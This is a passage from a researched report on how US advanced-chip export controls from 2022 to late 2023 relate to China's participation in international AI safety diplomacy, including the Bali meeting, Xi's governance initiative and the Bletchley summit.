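# China's AI safety diplomacy and the tightening of US chip controls since 2022

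## The chip controls and the AI safety diplomacy

Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to obtain a licence before sending China the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips or the equipment used to make them. It has also issued further rounds of rules. Over the same years the Chinese government has joined international talks on the risks of AI, signed some of the resulting texts and proposed its own. The United States was therefore seeking China's cooperation on AI safety while restricting its access to advanced chips, one of the main inputs to AI. Whether the controls changed how willingly China took part in such talks, or which ones it joined, is a separate question from the better-known one of whether they slowed Chinese AI.

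### Chips, licences and the Entity List

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train it, developers run data through the model, measure its errors, adjust the weights slightly and repeat this an enormous number of times. Most of the work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and many of those multiplications can run at once. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first built for computer graphics, are good at this, and the developer of a leading model links thousands of them together. The finished model needs the same kind of arithmetic every time somebody uses it, so a shortage of chips limits both the size of the models a country's firms can train and the number of people they can serve. Even a fast processor sits idle if data reaches it too slowly, so in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Karen Sutter counts high-bandwidth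 memory, along with GPUs, among the advanced semiconductors.

An export licence is a government document that authorises one specific export transaction. About 95 percent of items exported from the United States don't require one, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the rules for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. An exporter looks up the item on the bureau's Commerce Control List and then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use, any of which can trigger a licence requirement.

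A licence requirement falls short of a ban because BIS can approve applications, and its effect depends heavily on how BIS says it will treat them. When BIS issued the first chip controls, it set a "presumption of denial" for equipment going to advanced chip factories under Chinese ownership and promised case-by-case decisions for factories in China that belong to multinationals. Officials can tighten or relax the controls through the licences they grant, without changing the rules. The controls also apply outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over certain goods that foreign companies make with US technology, software or equipment. This matters a great deal because chip firms design chips in one country and manufacture them in another.

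According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), which the bureau last updated in November 2025, the Entity List names foreign businesses, research institutions, government bodies and individuals, and exporters need a licence to send them specified items. The usual policy is again a presumption of denial, though some entries are narrower. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides whom to list. It can list an organisation that has broken no American rule if it judges the organisation's activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Listings can directly affect safety diplomacy. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that hosted Chinese and Western scientists for a day-long forum on the safety of advanced AI in 2023, has been on the list since 2025.

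### What Washington said the controls were for

American officials gave a narrow reason and a broad one for the chip controls. BIS gave the narrow one in its press release for the first rules, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to produce military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to make its military planning faster and more accurate, and to commit human rights abuses. One senior official also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. In the formal notice of the rule, BIS (2022) shortened this to weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses.

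The broad aim of the controls was to keep the United States ahead. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported that BIS, in a public briefing six days after the announcement, tied the controls to the aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. The phrase came from a speech the month before by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. The Congressional Research Service likewise describes the controls as an effort to sustain American leadership in chips and AI while slowing China's development of competing capabilities.

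Sullivan has since explained in an interview with The Wire China how he reconciles the two. He said his team believed, even before ChatGPT, that computing power was central to advantage in AI, and that a lead in computing would sustain a lead in AI, "particularly for national security applications". He denied wanting to decouple the US and Chinese economies. He called the policy "small yard, high fence", meaning strict restrictions on a few technologies with deep military uses and normal trade in ordinary chips for games and electronics.

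The explanation is coherent, but it doesn't remove the difficulty for a Chinese reader. A GPU that can train a military model can train a commercial one, so chip controls restrict civilian companies too, whatever the motive. An American official had also said publicly that the purpose was the largest possible lead. That remark was quotable evidence for the claim, common in Chinese statements, that US technology restrictions are an attempt to hold China back.

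In its 2022 press release, BIS did not mention AI accidents or loss of human control over AI, and it did not offer to ease the controls in return for Chinese commitments on those risks. The idea of such a trade, or "chips for safety", must therefore have another source. Sullivan said that he wanted to compete with China while leaving room to cooperate on matters of mutual interest, and that keeping the controls to a "small yard" was partly meant to make Beijing cautious about retaliating. On that theory, the US could maintain the controls and hold the talks at the same time.

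### Who speaks for China on AI

Several Chinese bodies deal with foreigners about AI. The fullest account of how they divide the work is the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an outside analysis from 2026.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China in international talks on AI and tends to speak in broad principles such as safety, sovereignty and global governance. It has little technical capacity and relies on outside experts, above all an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The ministry's choice of which department leads its side in talks is informative. For the one round of government talks on AI with the Biden administration, it sent the department that handles North America and no arms control officials.

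The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and sets innovation policy, and one of its vice ministers has sometimes represented China at international meetings on AI safety. The ministry's language is closer to that of scientists. In 2021 its expert committee on AI governance issued ethical norms calling for AI to always remain under human control, and Xi Jinping's initiative on AI governance repeated the demand in 2023.

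The Ministry of Commerce handles chips as traded goods. It runs China's own export controls and trade measures, and it deals with AI when sanctions or cross-border deals are involved. It has more direct leverage than the diplomats, though higher-ranking bodies can overrule it in sensitive cases. The Cyberspace Administration of China is the main domestic regulator of online content, data and algorithms. Its director is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. The agency rarely negotiates abroad, but the standards bodies under it write the Chinese texts on AI risk that foreigners read most closely.

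Asia Society stresses that the Foreign Ministry cannot direct the economic planners, the cyberspace regulator, the police or the army. A Chinese diplomat's signature on an AI text is therefore better evidence of what Beijing will put on record than of what those other bodies will do. Similarly, if one ministry issues a conciliatory statement on AI in the same week that another issues an angry one on chips, this does not necessarily mean that Beijing has changed its mind.

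### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which have become distinct in English discussions of AI. A translator's note by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the usual distinction: safety is the prevention of accidents and unforeseen problems, and security is the prevention of deliberate abuse or sabotage. "AI safety" has also become shorthand for concern about catastrophe, such as systems that escape human control. Sheehan (2024) points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that *anquan* can cover all of this, as well as cybersecurity and the control of politically sensitive content.

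Official English versions translate the same Chinese word as both "safety" and "security", so they do not settle which is meant. In 2024, a standards committee under the cyberspace regulator issued a framework with "AI Safety Governance" in its English title. A few lines in, the copy that circulates as SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025) commits to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security".

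Analysts disagree about how much this matters. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thought it strongly resembled Western developers' thinking about catastrophic risk. Alex Colville disagrees in the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). He notes that ten of the seventeen had contributed to official standards that require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions. The standards list 31 risks to test for, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two gave a stock answer about the government's good work, and the third suggested some programmes but also praised official policy.

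Colville shows convincingly that political control comes first in the binding rules, but the rest of the vocabulary still has meaning. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that the second version of the framework warns about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons knowledge and about loss of human control, and includes countermeasures such as "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. A state can want to censor chatbots and also fear that they will help terrorists, so the word alone does not prove either motive.

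Context usually helps clarify what *anquan* means. In July 2024 the party leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, and Sheehan inferred the word's likely meaning from where the clause appears. It follows food, drugs and biosecurity in a passage on public safety, while the content of generative AI is covered in another section. He concluded that the leadership had large-scale dangers to the public in mind, but he could not say which ones.

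Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that an official of China's computer emergency centre presented the second framework as an aid to multilateral cooperation. An English translation came out with it. Sheehan and Singer nevertheless judge that it was meant mainly for a domestic audience, because the authorities released it during a Chinese cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly met a week later, and because the first version had already led to Chinese technical standards. On that reading, the framework is evidence of what Chinese experts worry about, but it isn't participation in safety diplomacy, which consists of attending, signing, proposing or hosting official talks and texts that deal with AI risks.

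### Channels and conduct

The bilateral channel consists of official talks between only the American and Chinese governments. Each side usually publishes its own summary of a meeting, called a readout, and the differences between the two can be as informative as the overlap. The multilateral channel includes the United Nations and the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain. At the United Nations, China's main theme is capacity building, which means helping poorer countries gain the skills, computing power and data to use AI.

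*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines track two dialogue as dialogue between non-state actors from different countries to build relationships and solve problems. Its example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on "red lines" for AI development. On the Chinese side, unofficial and official roles can overlap. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who has written with Western scientists on extreme AI risks, also chairs a national expert committee on AI governance.

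Cooperation between governments and cooperation between academics need not rise or fall together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) finds that the Chinese and US governments cooperate on AI much less than their academics do. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American authors in AI safety research since 2017, but the paper's figures stop before 2023, so they cannot show how the chip controls affected that partnership. The paper also distinguishes coordination, in which parties state shared views and act on their own, from collaboration, in which they work together. Signing a summit declaration is only coordination under this definition.

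Within the official channels, China's conduct can take five forms:

- **Attending.** This costs little and keeps a seat at the table. The rank of the delegate says something about the importance Beijing attaches to the meeting.
- **Signing.** China puts its name to a text, or co-sponsors one that another state has drafted. Sheehan warns against reading much into this. The declaration at Bletchley placed no new requirements on those who signed, and Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about being cut out of international governance, which was reason enough to sign.
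- **Proposing.** China drafts a text, founds a body or hosts a meeting. It takes more effort than a signature and allows Beijing to choose the subject, which may be development more than danger.
- **Declining.** China refuses talks, stays away from a meeting to which it had an invitation, or attends and withholds its signature.
- **Not being invited.** Here the choice belongs to the hosts, and nothing follows about Chinese willingness.

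Accounts of the diplomacy often don't make clear whether China refused to take part or wasn't asked. Siddiqui and colleagues, for example, write of China's "non-participation" in the intergovernmental statement at the 2024 Seoul summit, which could mean either.

### Three possible answers

China's participation may have shrunk under the chip controls, held, or moved to other venues. Each answer predicts a different pattern.

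| | Shrank | Held | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks with Washington | Beijing suspends or refuses them after new rules | They continue through new rules, with protests | They stall or stay thin |
| Summits with Western hosts | Lower-ranking delegates, fewer signatures | Similar rank and similar readiness to sign | Attendance without commitment |
| UN and China-led bodies | No growth, or decline | No marked change | More proposals, more hosting |

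A rise in Chinese proposals at the UN shows that China has moved its diplomacy there only if its activity elsewhere has also fallen. Otherwise, China has simply added a venue. The content of China's participation could also change without a drop in attendance, if Chinese delegates keep coming but use the meetings to complain about chips.

Timing alone is weak evidence that the chip controls caused a Chinese decision, because the United States changed its chip rules so often that almost any decision falls within months of a change. Other disputes also strained relations. In the Wire China interview, Sullivan agreed that tension spiked after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan in 2022 and after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. Asia Society attributes the end of the first government talks on AI to the change of administration in Washington and to their staffing by generalists,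 and doesn't mention chips. The controls could also have reduced China's participation without causing a visible decline, since Chinese interest in AI risk grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and participation might have risen faster without them. The strongest evidence would be a Chinese official naming the chip controls as the reason for refusing a meeting or a text, and China resuming talks once Washington relaxed them.

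## October 2022 to September 2023: the first chip rules

Before October 2022, China's AI diplomacy was modest and mostly about weapons, so China had little to cut back when the US introduced its first chip rules.

### Before the rule

In December 2021 Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, submitted a position paper on military AI to a conference in Geneva reviewing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This UN treaty covers arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, and its members also discuss autonomous weapons. Zhao (2021), in *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech*, reported that the position paper was China's first on regulating military AI.

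The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) urged the major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage". It called for weapons to stay under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time, and for governments to sort military uses of AI into tiers and regulate them accordingly. It did not propose banning any particular weapon or checking whether states complied.

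The paper ends with a complaint about technology restrictions, in which China opposed "overstretching the notion of national security" and called for the removal of "man-made barriers" in science and technology. China wrote this almost ten months before the chip rule, but other American restrictions were already in place. The Trump administration had blocked China from obtaining the most advanced Dutch lithography machines, as Sullivan recalled in his interview with The Wire China, and the Entity List already included Chinese AI companies and supercomputing centres. Anti-containment language, which presents US technology restrictions as an attempt to hold China back, was therefore part of China's AI diplomacy from the start. Its use in later texts isn't necessarily a reaction to the chip controls.

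In this period, China also signed on to non-binding AI guidelines from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, that ban social scoring and mass surveillance. CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021) noted that nobody expected Beijing to abolish its own mass surveillance as a result. In July 2022, China followed up the position paper with its *Working Paper of the People's Republic of China on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), which again described AI security as a challenge for all mankind.

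*Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, a commentary from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, explains the 2021 paper as an effort by Beijing to look like a responsible international player. That may well be right, and it would give Beijing little reason to leave talks when Washington restricts its access to chips, because leaving would damage that image without hurting the United States.

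### The rule of 7 October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) runs to many pages of the Federal Register, but its test for chips consists of two numbers. An exporter needed a licence to send a chip to China if it met both of these conditions:

- **Link speed.** The chip can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and leaving out its connections to ordinary working memory.
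- **Arithmetic speed.** The chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, come to 4,800 or more.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number a chip processes. Chips usually run faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length puts different chips on one scale. In BIS's example, a chip performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits, and the product is 4,800 either way. BIS named this measure total processing performance in its 2023 rule.

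Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, narrowly met both conditions. Nvidia rates it at 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and 312 × 16 is 4,992. Its link speed is exactly 600. The fit was probably deliberate, because the Commerce Department had already restricted the A100 in late August, weeks before publishing a general rule. Nvidia expected the August restrictions to affect about $400 million of sales in one quarter.

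On 7 November, a month after the rule, Nvidia confirmed that it was selling a substitute in China called the A800. Lee (2022), in *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, found a Chinese distributor's specifications that listed the chip's link speed as 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia had not reduced the arithmetic speed. BIS required a licence only for chips over both thresholds, so lowering the link speed was enough to avoid the requirement. BIS had also covered chips that customers could program to reach 600 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia stressed that nobody could reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit.

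The slower link hurts performance when thousands of chips work on one model, and an analyst quoted by Lee called the A800 a clear downgrade for that use. It was still far better than losing the A100 altogether. Fortune (2023) called it "a clever tweak" in an article on the Biden administration's move to stop such sales a year later. For most of this period, Chinese companies could legally buy a chip that did the same arithmetic as the restricted A100.

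BIS gave the makers of chipmaking equipment less room. It listed eleven kinds of deposition machine, which lay down the very thin films that form a chip's transistors and wiring, and required a licence to send any of them to China. It also imposed a control that depends on the customer. An exporter needed a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knew that it would help to make chips at a Chinese factory producing any of the following:

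- processors of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon;
- flash memory with 128 or more layers;
- working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or less.

BIS applied a similar control to goods that would help Chinese companies build chipmaking machines of their own.

The rules also restricted "US persons", meaning American companies, citizens and permanent residents, wherever they work. BIS required them to get a licence before shipping or servicing even wholly foreign equipment for the same kinds of factory. An American engineer could not repair a Japanese machine in an advanced Chinese memory plant without one. BIS based this requirement on an existing ban on helping foreign programmes for weapons of mass destruction. It reasoned that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it hard to tell where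 a chip would end up, so US persons needed a licence even if they did not know a chip's precise use.

BIS also extended its control over foreign-made goods bound for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. The equipment controls took effect on 7 October, the limits on US persons on 12 October, and the chip thresholds on 21 October.

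In explaining the rule, BIS cited China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030 and said it intended to limit China's ability to develop AI further for uses contrary to US interests. It also invited comments on whether the chip controls should be broader, which Chinese officials could have read as a sign that more controls would follow.

### Bali and the ethics paper

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met on the Indonesian island of Bali on 14 November, little more than five weeks after the rule. It was their first in-person meeting since Biden took office (Moon, 2022, *Talks between Joe Biden, Xi Jinping underway in Bali*). In August, Beijing had suspended talks with Washington on climate change and several other subjects after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan, but it did not suspend talks over chips.

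Xi raised the issue instead. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he told Biden that "suppression and containment will only strengthen the will" of the Chinese people. In the text carried by China Daily (2022), he added that starting a trade war or a technology war would "undermine international trade rules". Xi did not mention chips in that sentence, but Fortune (2022) reported it as a condemnation of moves like the chip rule. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2022), Biden promised to "compete vigorously" while keeping lines of communication open. The shared problems he listed included climate change, health security and food security. ChatGPT was still sixteen days from release, and the two governments had no official talks devoted to AI for either to break off.

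Two days after Bali, Li Song submitted a second position paper to a meeting of the same convention in Geneva, as Xinhua (2022) reported. The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) covers the ethics of AI in general. Although the meeting was about weapons, much of the paper deals with civilian matters such as privacy, biased data and the training of people who use AI products.

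Some of what China proposed is close to what Western researchers call AI safety. China asked governments to bear "worst-case scenarios" in mind and to set up early warning of risks. It said they should require developers to avoid releasing technologies prematurely and to keep AI under human control at all times. The next day, the Global Times' *China calls for strengthening AI ethical governance at Convention on Certain Conventional* (2022) quoted a Foreign Ministry spokesperson promising to work with other countries on AI's risks.

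China also used the paper to oppose "exclusive groups" and the "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development", a harsher complaint than its 2021 one. The chip rule is an obvious explanation for the change in tone, though China did not name the rule.

Li submitted the paper at a scheduled meeting 40 days after the rule, and Chinese officials may have drafted most of it beforehand. The submission shows that Beijing did not withdraw from this forum after the rule. It is less clear whether Beijing would have started something new in those weeks.

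### A trade complaint, retaliation and two more AI meetings

Over the next eight months, China challenged the chip controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO), took two economic measures of its own and joined two more international discussions of AI. The chip thresholds did not change during this time.

| Date | Chinese action | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2022 | Complaint at the WTO | Ministry of Commerce |
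| 16 February 2023 | Endorsement of a call to action on military AI in The Hague | Diplomats |
| 31 March to 21 May 2023 | Security review of Micron, an American memory-chip maker | Cyberspace Administration |
| 3 July 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium announced, effective 1 August | Ministry of Commerce and customs authorities |
| 18 July 2023 | Statement at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI | Ambassador to the UN |

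Four weeks after Xi's remark about trade rules, China filed its WTO complaint by requesting consultations with the United States, the first step in a dispute. The Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security, an objection Chinese diplomats had also made in the 2021 paper on military AI. The complaint had little chance of lifting the controls. Washington maintained that the WTO had no right to judge national security measures. The United States had also blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body for years, so an appeal could have left any ruling unresolved.

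The call to action in The Hague came out of a summit on the responsible military use of AI, hosted by the Dutch government with South Korea. The text, which is not binding, asks states to use military AI responsibly and in keeping with international law. China and the United States both endorsed it, less than two weeks after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. At the time, Washington was also pressing the Netherlands, home to the leading maker of lithography machines, ASML, to restrict its own exports to China. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay critical of the controls, describes the Dutch and Japanese as "unwillingly" dragged into the dispute. The Dutch role in that dispute would have given Beijing a good pretext to boycott the summit.

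Even so, China was selective about what it joined. It endorsed the broad Dutch text, but at the same summit it did not sign a US declaration on military AI with more detailed commitments.

The economic measures cost American companies more than the WTO complaint did. After reviewing Micron, the Cyberspace Administration told operators of critical infrastructure in China, on security grounds, to stop buying the company's products. Beijing also required licences for exports of gallium and germanium, the same kind of control that Washington had placed on chips. The metals are used in chips, fibre optics and solar cells, and China is the dominant producer of gallium and a leading producer of germanium.

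Sullivan told The Wire China that China had been "cautious" in how sharply it retaliated, and that the limits on the two metals were "quite manageable". He credited that restraint to the narrowness of the American controls. He was defending his own policy, however, and Beijing might have held back for other reasons, such as the availability of the A800 or a wish not to frighten foreign investors.

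Fifteen days after China announced export restrictions on metals used in chips, its ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, spoke at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, which Britain had called. Zhang set out principles for governing AI, including that it must remain safe and controllable, and argued for the UN to take a central role. He also accused some developed countries of obstructing the technological progress of others in pursuit of dominance.

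### Were trade and AI diplomacy separate?

The simplest reading of the year is that Beijing left complaints about chips to the trade authorities while its AI diplomats carried on. This fits the dates, since China took part in three AI discussions after the rule, as many as in the year or so before it, and none of the three retaliatory or legal steps in the table interrupted them.

The division of labour between trade and AI bodies was not strict. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI and is not a trade body, conducted the Micron review. China also kept taking part in the AI meetings and used them partly to protest against technology restrictions, first in the ethics paper and then in Zhang's speech.

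China's three AI contributions were a position paper, a non-binding endorsement and a speech. They created no new obligations and did not require China to negotiate AI risks with the United States alone. The chip controls could not have closed a bilateral channel on AI because none existed. There were also so few events that a single absence, for example from The Hague, would have made the same year look like a retreat.

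The Cairo Review draws the opposite conclusion about the controls as a whole. It argues that US policy "has blocked" an international system for AI safety, because no safeguards can work worldwide without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. That reason is hard to dispute, but the essay gives no example from this first year of China refusing an AI meeting or text because of chips, and it credits the summit process that Britain began in late 2023 with "much progress". The argument is stronger as a criticism of Washington, which may have lost interest in common rules once it had decided to keep China behind, a possibility that China's attendance at meetings can't rule out.

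The contrast with Taiwan is more informative. The Wire China's interviewer listed the Speaker's visit and the balloon among the episodes after which Beijing would "freeze relations", but he did not list the chip rule. The rule may have angered Beijing less, or Beijing may have judged that it had more to lose by breaking off contact. The A800 also reduced the rule's impact, so China's restraint in 2022 and early 2023 is a poor guide to how it would respond once Washington restricted that chip as well.

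## Late 2023: tighter rules, Bletchley and the Biden–Xi agreement

On 17 October 2023 the United States moved to stop sales to China of the A800, which had softened the first round of controls for Chinese buyers. China still went ahead with AI diplomacy over the next thirty days. Xi Jinping launched proposals for governing AI worldwide, China signed the declaration of the first global summit on AI safety, and Xi and Joe Biden agreed to start talks between their governments on AI.

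| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September | Britain invites China to its AI summit |
| 17 October | BIS announces the new chip rule |
| 18 October | Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing |
| 1–2 November | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| 15 November | Xi and Biden meet at Woodside, California |
| 17 November | The new chip rule takes effect |

BIS gave exporters a month's notice, so the rule took effect two days after Xi met Biden. But Washington told Nvidia in October to stop shipping some of the most important chips immediately.

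### The rule of 17 October

After studying its first controls for a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that some chips they didn't cover were "nearly comparable" for training AI models. JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* explained that the bureau therefore dropped link speed as a test. The A800 differed from the restricted A100 only in its slower links, so the new rules covered it too.

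BIS kept its measure of arithmetic speed, now called total processing performance (TPP), and defined it more precisely:

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second (in trillions) × bit length

In each of these steps, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The industry counts that as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the exporter must use whichever gives the highest TPP. BIS ignores the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for chips that can skip zeros in a grid of numbers.

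The new element was performance density, TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Only processing circuits with non-planar transistors count towards the area. BIS wanted to stop customers from buying many small chips that together would equal a restricted one. If a manufacturer cut a chip with a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, far below the old limit of 4,800. But each would still have a density of about 6.04, which is high enough to require a licence under the new rule.

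For data-centre chips going to China, BIS set two tiers:

| Tier | Which chips fall into it | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Lower | TPP of 2,400 to just under 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to just under 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which reviews it for 25 days and can object |

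Chips for other uses, such as gaming, escape both tiers if their TPP is below 4,800. Above that, they need only the advance notice.

### Why Nvidia could sell the H20 but not the A800

After the rule, Nvidia designed a new chip for China, the H20. The figures below are the commonly published specifications. Data sheets count each multiply-and-add step as two operations, so the TPP is speed times bit length.

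| | A100 and A800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second at 16 bits | 312 trillion | 148 trillion |
| TPP | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 |
| Chip area | 826 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Performance density | 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91 |

The A800 met both of the upper tier's alternative tests, either of which was enough to require a licence. The H20 fell outside both tiers. Its TPP was 32 points below 2,400, and its density was below the 3.2 threshold for chips with a lower TPP. Nvidia could therefore sell it to China without a licence or advance notice until Washington added a further requirement in 2025. Nvidia's engineers probably worked backwards from the thresholds, since such a narrow miss is hard to explain otherwise.

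The H20 has almost the same area as the A100 but does less than half as much arithmetic per second. This gives it a low performance density, which made the density test easier to pass. The two tiers also set no limits on memory or link speed, so Nvidia could keep both fast.

### A wider net and a new justification

BIS also extended the licence requirement to many other countries, in response to reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. Exporters could generally expect approval for countries not under an American arms embargo, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China or another embargoed country. BIS also asked for comments on regulating cloud providers, which rent out computing power.

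On the same day, BIS issued a companion rule on chipmaking equipment and, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, added 13 Chinese organisations to the Entity List.

The official purpose was still to limit China's military power, but BIS now wrote much more about advanced AI models. It warned that large models could help design weapons of mass destruction and assist with cyberattacks, which also worry safety researchers. Two weeks later, at Bletchley, American officials signed a text that treated the misuse of powerful AI as a danger for countries to address together, although BIS had just cited similar dangers as a reason to keep chips from China.

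China's foreign ministry accused the United States of violating the principles of competition and a market economy (Henshall and Gordon, *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, 2023).

### Xi's initiative, less than a day later

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October, less than a day after the chip rule. He made the announcement while opening the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering of countries connected with China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) presented the initiative as a response to "hard-to-predict risks and challenges".

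The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) asked governments to set up testing based on levels of risk, keep AI under human control, prevent terrorists and criminal groups from misusing it, and be prudent about its military use. It also called for developing countries to have more say in the rules and for governments to discuss a new international institution for AI within the United Nations. It set no deadlines, offered no specific sum of money and proposed no way to check compliance. The initiative did not name the United States, but its objection to "unilateral coercive measures" plainly fits the chip controls.

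The Initiative was probably not a reply to the new rule. Chinese officials could hardly have written it overnight, and China's AI diplomacy had included complaints about technology restrictions since 2021. The officials may well have expected tighter controls when they wrote it, but the announcement does not show how Beijing reacted to this particular rule.

The British summit, two weeks away, may better explain the timing, since launching the Initiative allowed Beijing to arrive with a position of its own. On 23 October China also sent the text to the UN Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). Beijing was already promoting its proposals through its own forum and the UN, but it had not given up on meetings hosted by Western governments.

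### The invitation to Bletchley

On 19 September, four weeks before the chip rule, Britain invited China to its AI summit, according to LBC's *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023). The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI risks "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech". The invitation came shortly after news that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* reported that the Chinese embassy could not immediately say whether anyone would attend.

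Objections came from within the governing Conservative Party. On 26 October Liz Truss, prime minister the year before, wrote to ask her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw China's invitation. "No reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit, she wrote, citing its attitude to international law. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* quotes a passage of the letter in which she argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. She preferred to work with allies, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported that some critics compared the invitation to appeasement.

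Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers. His deputy, Oliver Dowden, confirmed that China had accepted its invitation. LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023) reported that Sunak still could not say "with 100% certainty" that Chinese officials would come.

The Bletchley declaration had no enforcement provisions, so Truss's valid point about enforcement applied to every government there. The practical question was whether the hosts could usefully discuss AI risks without one of the technology's main developers. Jeffrey Ding, a specialist on Chinese technology at George Washington University, thought China's inclusion was important for that reason.

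### What China did at the summit

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, to the Bletchley summit. At the opening session on 1 November, he shared the stage with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, whose department had tightened the chip controls fifteen days earlier. The session gave Beijing an obvious opportunity to protest publicly.

Instead, Wu said that China was willing to increase "dialogue and communication in AI safety", according to Reuters, and to help build an international system to govern AI. In extracts published in RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), he called for testing and assessment, and for governments to use AI itself to prevent risks. Several of his sentences closely followed Xi's Initiative, including one about all countries' equal right to develop AI, which some listeners took as a reference to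 the chip controls. CGTN (2023), a Chinese state broadcaster, said the delegation promoted the Initiative at the summit and took part in discussions on AI safety. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reports that the delegation also asked for developing countries to have a greater voice.

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to the declaration that day. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) is mainly about "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time. The signatories recognised that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because people fail to control them. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

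The signatories agreed to do the following:

- identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them;
- develop their own policies based on risk, which could include safety tests, more openness from developers and public research;
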